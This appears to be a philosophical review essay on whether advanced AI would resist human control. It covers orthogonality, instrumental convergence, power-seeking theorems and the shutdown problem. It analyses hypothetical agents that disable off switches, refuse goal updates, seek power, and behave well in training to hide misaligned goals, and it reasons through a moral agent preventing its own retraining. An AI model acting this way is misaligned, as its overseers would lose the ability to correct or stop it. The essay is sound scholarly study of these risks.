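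Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligence could reason about ethics better than people can, but doubted that this would change what it wanted. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead, can only compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. By that standard, keeping the paperclip goal nearly always wins. The exceptions are strange cases, such as one Häggström describes in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the first machine adopts the ecosystem goal, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first machine then changes its goal because doing so would produce more paperclips.

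He also distinguished being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player can certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it may correctly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad, because a clever agent is less likely than a stupid one to believe something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. It can also agree that killing everyone would be bad in the sense of causing suffering, and do it anyway.

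This reply refutes the charge of ambiguity. If both premises use "intelligence" in the general sense, the orthogonality premise means that even an agent with superb ethical reasoning might have almost any final goal. The argument is then valid, and the dispute is about whether that premise is true. Müller and Cannon's evidence against it is that people sometimes change their goals after reflection. Häggström attributes these changes to people's confusion about what their final goals are.

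But Häggström's reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that the machine starts with a definite final goal and judges every alternative by it. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't move beyond making paperclips, Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips would never have been its real goal. He concedes that this answer is a little circular. We can't learn much about resistance to control from either side's case, because the escape premise assumes that people would lose control.

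### Whether reflection would improve a machine's goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that a machine could start with a definite goal unless the goal was very simple. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left to use it. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine must learn what its goal is. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard for judging a final goal seems to be the real final goal.

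Petersen's solution is to make coherence the standard. The machine adjusts its beliefs and half-specified goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want, as Ebenezer Scrooge does when he comes to value good cheer over money.

The argument from coherence to ethics has more steps. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, or it will keep undoing its own plans. Software can copy and rebuild itself, so for a machine there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen argues that the machine would also see no sharp line between its past selves and its designers. It would regard the designers as earlier participants in the same project and try to learn what they wanted paperclips for, which would lead it to make useful ones. The designers' goals are connected to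 other people's, so the machine would eventually reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

The argument's weakest step is the one from the designers to the machine. An agent can know exactly why it was made and not care. Many people, for example, use contraception even though they know that natural selection shaped their sexual desires to produce children. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, size and shape. Overall, he puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at only about 30%.

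Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on ethics. He considers a machine ordered to make people happy that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Its programmers protest that this is obviously a mistake. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its concepts are imprecise and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. Loosemore thinks it would be incoherent for such a machine to know this and still ignore overwhelming evidence that it had gone wrong. A machine that habitually ignored evidence would never have become superintelligent.

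An early commenter gave the standard reply. Suppose the programmers wrote code to maximise "benevolence" but defined it badly, so the code maximises B001 instead. The machine may understand that they meant B002, but why would a machine that maximises B001 rewrite itself to maximise B002? The objection shows that the programmers made a mistake, but the machine has made none by its own standard.

This reply is correct for a machine that wants B001. But if the machine's goal is to do what its programmers meant, their protest is strong evidence that it has misunderstood them, and a smarter machine should take more notice of it. Loosemore has described a promising design, in which the machine checks its plans against its makers' intentions, but he hasn't shown that every intelligent machine would have it.

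In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung defends orthogonality by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and have no interest in acting on them. It could reconsider its final goal, but would usually lack a reason to change it. In a summary for a wider audience, Dung compares the superintelligence to someone who wants their football team to win. Changing that goal would be bad for the team, because the person might then join the other side.

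As opposing evidence, Dung reports an argument by Peter Railton, based partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that the ability to respond to moral considerations may develop together with other kinds of intelligence, so that removing one might damage the other. Dung also cites Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This example is weak, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had reason to leave whatever their moral insight. Railton's suggestion is more serious. It is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, since it doesn't rule out an amoral superintelligence, but if it is right, such a machine might be unlikely. Dung replies that understanding doesn't bring motivation. This reply works best for a machine whose goal is already fixed, and less clearly for one that acquires its goals and its understanding together.

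According to a more ambitious argument, any sufficiently intelligent agent would be motivated to act morally. The argument assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it (moral internalism). Häggström concedes that a strong enough version of these assumptions would defeat his reply to Müller and Cannon, though he doubts that such a version is true. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so holding both views is less common than those figures suggest.

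Dung argues that internalism wouldn't protect anyone even if it were true. Internalists already have to explain people who talk fluently about right and wrong but feel no pull to act on it, and they usually answer that such people aren't making genuine moral judgements. They would say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. A machine unable to make moral judgements might not count as a superintelligence, since it wouldn't surpass people in every domain, but it would be no easier to stop if it outdid them in all the others.

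Dung also cites some evidence from existing systems. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and train a system to collect as much of it as possible. Systems can become very good at collecting many different rewards, including pointless ones. Some video-game programs, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. So, at least in narrow tasks, a system can be skilled without having sensible goals. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system with very broad abilities on an equally wide variety of rewards.

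There is also a position between complete freedom and convergence on a single morality. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that reflection might change an agent's goals until they settled at one of several stable points. Designers would then have some choice, but they would have to start the agent near a stable point they liked. This seems at least as plausible as either extreme.

### A moral machine might disobey

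People who expect intelligence to bring moral insight usually offer this as reassurance, and in one way it is. But Armstrong argued in 2012 that if every superintelligence inevitably converges on the true morality, its makers can't prevent this, and in that sense can't control it. One commenter thought that believers in convergence would happily accept this conclusion and approve of whatever the machine did, but Armstrong replied that he knew quite a few who hadn't thought it through.

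A moral agent would have no reason to object to most orders, such as translating a letter, but it would object if its operators ordered it to do wrong. If a company told it to falsify the results of a drug trial, the agent could refuse and still let the company retrain or replace it, which would be disobedience but not resistance. But if it knew the company would retrain it to get the results falsified, its concern for the patients would also give it a reason to prevent the retraining. The more clearly it saw the harm, the stronger that reason would be. It might also have moral reasons to allow the retraining, such as respect for lawful authority or the belief that it could be wrong.

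Petersen gives an example of this kind, though to make a different point. A mad scientist wants revenge on her first boss, who ran an office supply store, so she builds a machine to turn everything into paperclips. On his account, the machine would look beyond her intentions to other people's goals, and so would not do what she built it to do. Most people would be glad of that, but she would have lost control of her machine.

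Moral insight could also set a machine against people in general. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2014 book, which raises the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon likewise think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, although they don't advocate it. People would try to stop a machine that reached such a conclusion, and they might be unable to tell whether it was acting on a moral truth they had missed or on a badly specified goal. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* suggests that conflicts between the goals a superintelligence might adopt could instead leave it unable to act.

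Even if greater intelligence did bring better values, smarter machines would not necessarily resist control less, because they might resist good operators less but bad operators more.

### Intelligence without goals

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, by LeCun and Zador, argues that people expect machines to want power because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in human evolution, since clever primates could use their intelligence to gain status and have more offspring. But intelligence, like horns, can help an animal dominate without creating the drive to do so. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which machines have not been through. Even among animals, intelligence and the drive to dominate don't always go together. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies,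 while the males often fight for dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Their main point matches Bostrom's thesis, although they are far less worried than he is. They disagree with him when they add that AI can therefore serve "whatever goals we set for it". This assumes that people will succeed in setting the goals they intend, a practical difficulty that Bostrom's footnote leaves open.

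*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange about the article. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that a robot doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because even the goal of fetching coffee could give it a reason to disable someone who might try. LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, any more than they would build a car without brakes. He also expected machines to be easier to govern than people, since engineers can alter a machine's objective directly. His argument now relied on competent engineering rather than on machines' lack of evolved drives. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that the dispute came down to whether people can handle misaligned values, and he wasn't sure that they can.

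The same distinction helps in assessing claims about current systems. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines an experiment that led Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to say that chatbots "want to survive like we do." The researchers had instructed a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, then shown it an email saying that the company no longer shared that aim and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, he referred to any sufficiently intelligent agent with "the ability to create subgoals". An agent creates subgoals to reach some other goal, and in this experiment the researchers had supplied that goal.

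Bengio and colleagues build this separation into their Scientist AI, a proposed system with knowledge but no goals. In their account, the degree of agency depends on intelligence, how strongly a system pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be brilliant and have strong wishes but can do nothing to fulfil them. Goal pursuit affects a system's motive to resist control, and affordances affect its ability to do so, so a developer could in principle reduce either one without making the system less intelligent.

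Answering questions can still affect the world. An election forecast might change how people vote, and a system could in theory choose self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They also argue that a system can understand agents without being one, just as a scientist can study deception without deceiving anyone.

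However, as they acknowledge, the separation is easy to undo. Someone could ask the system what to do next to reach a goal, do it, report the result, and ask again. The person and the system together would then form an agent, and a short program could take the person's place. The goal would come from whoever asked the first question. So even if a Scientist AI had no wish to resist control, someone might still use it to build an agent that did.

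Developers also have strong incentives to build agents directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. They cite Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth on the order of 10 quadrillion dollars. Even an adviser that knows everything leaves its user to do the work, so a product that also does the work will often sell better.

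In their 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues observed that the leading companies were increasingly focused on building agents that plan and act on their own across almost every task people can perform. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are a narrower example, since each agent works to improve its score on one benchmark.

Developers and users supply the goals, so this trend doesn't show that intelligence produces them. It shows that a system's ability to work without goals gives little protection when people prefer to give it some. An agent booking a flight has a modest goal, but it needs a means of payment to pursue it. Russell and LeCun were arguing about whether a goal that modest could be a reason to resist.

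## Would almost any goal give an agent a reason to resist control?

Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general claim. According to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both expected an advanced agent to want to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wanted. Bostrom's reason was that such things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for many different goals and in many different situations. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence. Applied to an off switch, the argument runs roughly as follows:

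1. The agent has a final goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It can do more for the goal while it is running than after someone has switched it off.
3. It notices that someone might switch it off, and sees what this would mean for its goal.
4. It finds a way to prevent this.
5. By the standard of its own goal, preventing it costs less than being switched off.
6. So the agent prevents it.

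Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense of skill at planning, matters at steps 3 and 4. A chess program has no representation of the computer it runs on, so it can't foresee being unplugged. An agent that plans only an hour ahead won't react to a shutdown scheduled for next month. An agent that does foresee the shutdown still has to find a way to prevent it, such as disabling the switch or persuading the operator not to use it. Skill also matters at step 5, because a more skilful agent is less likely to fail. Carlsmith likewise limits the claim to agents that are intelligent and strategic enough and that plan in suitable ways.

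Steps 1 and 2 are about the agent's goal. A stupid agent and a clever one with the same goal have the same reason to stay switched on, even if the stupid one doesn't recognize it.

Step 2 is false for some goals. An agent that wants only to end its own existence would welcome being switched off. An agent that wants to cure cancer might welcome it too, if its operators plan to replace it with a better system that has the same goal. Staying on promotes its goal if the alternative is that nobody does the work, but not if the better system would take over. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The thesis therefore depends on how many goals make step 2 true, which several researchers have tried to work out mathematically.

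### Counting goals

Imagine an agent in a lobby. It can either switch itself off for good or go through a door into a hall, pick one of three rooms, and stay there forever. It can therefore end up in four places, counting "off". The agent's goal gives each place a reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The reward for "off" represents how much the goal favours a world in which the agent isn't running.

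Suppose we know nothing about the goal, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. A perfectly patient agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it heads for the best of the four places. Each place is equally likely to be the best, so the agent switches itself off in 1/4 of cases and avoids shutdown in the other 3/4. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 99 cases out of 100.

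In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for Markov decision processes, which are models with a list of states, a list of actions, and fixed probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. They represented a highly intelligent agent by an optimal policy, a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. This is close to Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence, taken to its limit in a single environment.

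The theorem concerns "most" reward functions, where "most" means most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the possible outcomes. For example, the rewards 10, 7, 4 and 1 can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most of the arrangements. The same holds for any other set of four different numbers. Turner and colleagues proved that patient optimal agents tend in this sense to avoid a state they can never leave, if they could settle in several other states instead. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, such an agent tends not to walk into a ghost and end the game, even though most of the reward functions counted look nothing like the game's actual score.

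They also defined a state's power as roughly the average reward that an optimal agent could go on to collect from there, across the possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state s, V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from s, and 𝔼 is the average over reward functions R. A reward one step later is worth γ times as much as the same reward now, so an agent with a discount factor γ close to 1 is very patient. In the example, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hall's power approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, because the agent there can take the best of three draws.

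An optimal agent doesn't always seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which the action that leads to more power is a needless detour for two thirds of goals. An impatient agent is also less likely to avoid shutdown. If it cares only about the next step, it compares "off" with the hall and ignores the rooms, so in the example it avoids shutdown for only half of goals.

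Turner and colleagues warned that real tasks are often only partly observable, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that the theorem doesn't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency doesn't depend on optimality. It also appears in many less capable agents, provided that they are "retargetable", which means roughly that moving the rewards around changes what the agent chooses. So the counting argument can apply to an agent that is far from superintelligent, as long as the agent is competent enough for its goal to affect its behaviour.

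### When goals are not random draws

The 3/4 figure depends entirely on how we draw the rewards. Here are some other ways of drawing them for the same patient, optimal agent.

| How the rewards are drawn | Chance that the agent avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| "Off" between 0 and 1/2, each room between 0 and 1 | 31/32 |
| All four places between 0 and 1 | 3/4 |
| One draw for "off" and one shared by all three rooms | 1/2 |
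| "Off" between 0 and 2, each room between 0 and 1 | 3/8 |
| "Off" always gets the highest reward | 0 |

The agent is equally intelligent in every row. A developer who rewards only finished work might push agents towards the top of the table, while one who successfully trains them to stop when asked would push them towards the bottom. Turner and colleagues noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice.

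The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the ways its values could be rearranged. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so the number of possible rearrangements is weak evidence of what it will do. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime.

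Thorstad also shows that the same counting can favor a harmless outcome. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in any of twelve states in Dreamland, and its other choice is our three rooms, there are fifteen places to end up. By the same reasoning as before, the agent goes to Dreamland in 12/15 of cases. If this worked, people could make a dangerous machine harmless by offering it enough harmless states. If it wouldn't work because the machine would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict what the machine will do about shutdown.

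The second answer seems right. If a machine's goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to prefer counting one sheep over another. But this doesn't refute the informal argument, because it matters a great deal to that goal whether the machine is running a factory or sitting in Dreamland. An agent has a reason to stay on if doing so lets it change something it cares about, and most of the goals people give machines are about changing something. The goals of deployed systems might therefore favour staying on more often than random goals do, unless developers also train the systems to accept being stopped.

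### Goals that come from training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring the argument closer to real systems, whose goals come from training. They started from the fact that many goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

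Krakovna and Kramar call the goals that fit an agent's training its training-compatible goal set. They then consider the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or go on to other states that it never saw in training. If its goal makes shutting down the best option, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to makes going on the best option. Training never involved either state, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour going on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is again 3/4 when n is 3.

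This model is tilted further against shutdown than the lobby example in one respect, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other rewards repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth about 100 in total, so the shutdown reward would have to exceed 100 for the agent to prefer it.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions the proof needs. The agent must learn a goal in training, and must be equally likely to learn any goal in the set. There must be finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, and a high discount factor. The new situation must be so different that the agent can't get back to any state it met in training. The ban on negative rewards matters because an agent that lost something at every step could prefer to stop.

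A second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), challenges the assumption that all goals in the set are equally likely. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. You have never been in this situation, so all four responses are compatible with your past behavior. Yet nobody would put the chance that you walk away at one in four, because you have learned from other cases that stealing is wrong and that snakes can be dangerous. Thorstad cites evidence that large language models also learn general features of situations and use them in new ones, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

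This objection rules out n/(n + 1) as a forecast for such models, but it doesn't show that they will generalise as people want. The CoinRun agent, for example, carried the wrong lesson over to a new situation. Thorstad replies, in his other 2026 paper, that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that misgeneralisation should become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of cases. He also accepts that current training may give systems too little experience of shutdown requests.

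Training could even favour the dangerous goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system with misaligned goals that expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It behaves well throughout training to avoid the penalties, and the high rewards it earns reinforce its misaligned goals. To do this, the system must work out what its supervisors want and when they are watching, so intelligence would help a bad goal survive training. But the same ability would help a system with good goals earn its rewards, and we can't tell from the argument which kind of goal is likely to arise first.

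### An agent that can reach the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives an argument that doesn't rely on counting goals. The argument concerns an agent that can try to stop someone from pressing its shutdown button, try to get someone to press it, or leave the button alone. Thornley proves that under some innocent-looking conditions, the agent will often try to prevent or cause the pressing.

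The central theorem rests on six assumptions:

- Which of two options the agent prefers doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between two prospects that it considers equally good.
- It plans ahead by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards from there.
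- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 4. The chance that someone presses the shutdown button is 10% if the agent tries to prevent it, 50% if it leaves the button alone, and 90% if it tries to get the button pressed. The expected value of trying to prevent shutdown is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone and 4.6 for trying to get it pressed. The agent will therefore try to prevent shutdown, and would give up as much as 2.4 in value to do so rather than leave the button alone. If it valued shutdown at 10 and staying on at 4, it would try to get the button pressed, which would also be a problem for its operators. It has no reason to interfere only when it has no preference between the two, so some designers try to build agents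 without such preferences.

An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that a more patient agent will sacrifice more to manipulate the shutdown button. If an agent gains 1 unit of value for each day it stays on, its future is worth about 10 units at a daily discount factor of 0.9 and about 100 at 0.99. An agent with the higher factor would give up ten times as much to stay on, though it may be no more intelligent than one with the lower factor.

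Most of the six assumptions describe an agent that thinks clearly and plans ahead, so we might expect a more intelligent agent to satisfy them better. A confused agent might leave the button alone because it can't work out that the button matters. But the last assumption concerns what the agent cares about, and an agent can be intelligent without being indifferent to tampering.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that Thornley describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it finds on a walk than leave it, but once told to drop it, would rather obey. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running might prefer to stop once someone has asked it to.

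A shutdown request could change what the agent believes. People don't usually shut down a useful machine without a reason, so an urgent request is evidence that something is going wrong. Suppose the agent in the numerical example receives such a request and now assigns a 10% chance to carrying on leading to a disaster worth −100. Staying on is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is less than the 4 it assigns to shutdown, so the agent will prefer to shut down.

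The agent could also care about the request for its own sake. An agent that respects people's wishes may not mind avoiding shutdown when nobody has asked it to stop, but object to avoiding it once someone has. This breaks the last of Thornley's assumptions, because such an agent cares whether it has tampered with the button.

Thorstad's distinction is important here because resistance means acting against an authorised person, and an agent that stays on when nobody wants it off isn't resisting. But both effects of the request depend on the agent caring about the right things. A machine that wants only paperclips learns from an urgent request that its operators are upset, and perhaps that it should act quickly. It counts a disaster for people as a loss only if the disaster reduces the number of paperclips. Thorstad says that people who believe shutdown will be difficult need to argue that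 advanced agents would be this indifferent to human wishes, or badly confused about them. That is fair, but people who expect requests to work also need to argue that agents will care about human wishes and understand them well enough.

How much a request changes the agent's beliefs also depends on how much the agent trusts the person asking. If the request raised its estimate of disaster only to 2%, staying on would still be worth 7.8, so the agent would resist. A more intelligent agent might understand the reasons for a request better, but it might also be justifiably more confident in its own contrary opinion.

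### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence includes an inference. Because certain things would help an agent to reach its goal, he concludes that many agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
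- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire. The money would be useful, but Gallow doesn't value it more than the time it would take to get it, and would probably fail anyway.

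People have told Gallow that a superintelligence would have to give up little to get such things. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this objection assumes something about its desires. Gallow is right that whether an hour's delay is a loss depends on the agent's desires, but its chance of succeeding also depends on its ability. A superintelligence trying to become a billionaire would be less likely to fail than Gallow would, whatever it wanted the money for.

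Thorstad's third claim matters for arguments about human extinction, and he is right that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish it. Showing that an agent would resist control requires much less. An agent that disables its off switch to finish a spreadsheet has resisted control even if it has no interest in ruling anybody. Thorstad's point about having several goals is also weaker here than in the case of world domination, because fewer values would stop an agent from ignoring a shutdown command it considered a mistake than would stop it from disempowering humanity.

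Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would have goals as crude as the usual examples. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it said it would not, giving sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that such models can recognise a bad reading of an instruction. It is weak evidence about what they would do because a system can understand morality without being motivated by it, as Dung points out.

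Gallow tested the second claim with decision theory by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires would favour the first and infinitely many would favour the second. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia's desires are equally likely to favour either.

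That is consistent with the figure of 3/4. The agent in the lobby has four plans, one for each place it could end up, and each is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four begin by going through the door. So a bias appears when one choice leads to more choices later. Gallow finds that Sia would be biased towards actions that leave her more options, towards leaving less to chance, and towards keeping her present desires. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

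These biases may also be small. Gallow counts Sia as biased towards one of n actions if her chance of choosing it is better than 1/n, so with ten actions, an 11% chance is enough. The biases can also conflict. When a critic asked about a particular case, Gallow replied, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out".

Gallow also invited critics to suggest a better way of distributing probability over desires. The obvious candidate is the range of goals that developers and users actually give AI systems. One of Gallow's examples is a Sia who wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has a reason not to be switched off on the way to the shop, but none to hoard resources or redesign herself, since that would delay the milk. For everyday goals like this, an agent has a much stronger reason to avoid shutdown than to seek power in general, although that reason lasts only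 until the task is done.

### Which kinds of power are useful for every goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original thesis. Tarsney treats power as the range of results an agent could bring about, where a result is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that we know almost nothing about its goal. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, no goal is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Tarsney then proves how the agent will tend to choose between two options, X and Y, under each of four senses in which X might give more power.

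| Sense in which X gives more power than Y | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every result that Y does, and some others | It is more likely to choose X than Y |
| X extends the results that Y offers in every direction | It is almost certain to choose X |
| X offers every result that Y would after some relabelling of the outcomes, and some others | It is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
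| X extends the relabelled results in every direction | It is more likely to choose X than Y |

Surviving usually gives an agent more power in the first sense. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so only one result is open to it. If it survived, it could probably produce the same result by doing nothing, and it would have other options. In the lobby example, this would be like the agent being able to switch itself off after looking at the rooms. It could lose only time by going through the door.

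Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation. It is least convincing when someone has asked the agent to stop. Disabling the switch and then sitting idle is a different outcome from obeying, so an agent that wants to obey can't get what it wants that way.

Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with an unknown goal will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. Option Y lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that likes all but one of the outcomes does better with X, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, while Y gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with Y, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We can't say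 which option gives the agent more power without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

In most real choices, gaining one kind of power means giving up another, so the theorems may often predict nothing. The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every agent would want it if getting it didn't require giving up too much. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and relatively uninformative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful have many rivals.

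Greater intelligence could strengthen the incentive to seek power. A weak agent that tries to seize control will probably fail and lose whatever it had, so it has good reason not to try. If the agent becomes more capable and its chance of success rises, the attempt may become worthwhile even though its goal hasn't changed. The incentive also depends on how much the agent would gain. Tarsney notes that near-absolute power might not tempt an agent that already expects to do very well without it.

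Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from somebody else. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza together are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Similarly, an agent whose operators always gave way to it would have no need to resist them. Conflict starts when the agent and its operators want different things and neither will give way.

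### Letting someone change your goals

Operators can also control an agent by changing its goals. Bostrom expected agents to resist this, since keeping a goal is usually the best way to achieve it. Häggström's paperclip machine is an example. Gallow's results partly support Bostrom's expectation. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

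Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't violate this requirement just by giving up a goal. Suppose that a machine pursues the goal of making paperclips until noon and then abandons it. After noon it no longer has that goal, so it can stop making paperclips without failing to pursue a goal it has.

The best reply to the timing argument is that the machine decides while it still has its original goal. Suppose that at eleven o'clock the operators offer it an update that will change its goal at noon. Accepting would be a poor way to achieve the paperclip goal it has at eleven, so it will refuse. The timing argument works better for a machine that simply loses its goal, or one whose goal covers only what it achieves while it has that goal.

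Even if Southan and colleagues are right, they have shown only that a rational agent may let its goals change, not that it is likely to. Their argument is also less helpful with an off switch. Until someone presses the switch, the machine still has its goal and whatever reason that goal gives it to prevent the shutdown.

### What greater intelligence adds

The lobby example can also separate the effect of intelligence from that of the goal. Suppose an agent sometimes misjudges which option its goal favours. The table shows how often it avoids shutdown as its judgement improves. The last two columns are averages over many agents. In one group, 3/4 of the goals favour a room, which is what happens when we draw all four rewards from the same distribution. In the other group only 3/8 do, which can happen when "off" tends to get higher rewards.

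| How often the agent judges correctly | Its goal favours a room | Its goal favours shutdown | Average when 3/4 of goals favour a room | Average when 3/8 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |

In the first group, smarter agents avoid shutdown more often, so people who expect goals to be roughly random have some reason to expect more intelligent machines to resist more. In the second group, the same improvement in judgement makes agents avoid shutdown less often. In both groups, becoming smarter makes agents better at acting on a preference their goals already gave them, rather than giving them a wish to stay on.

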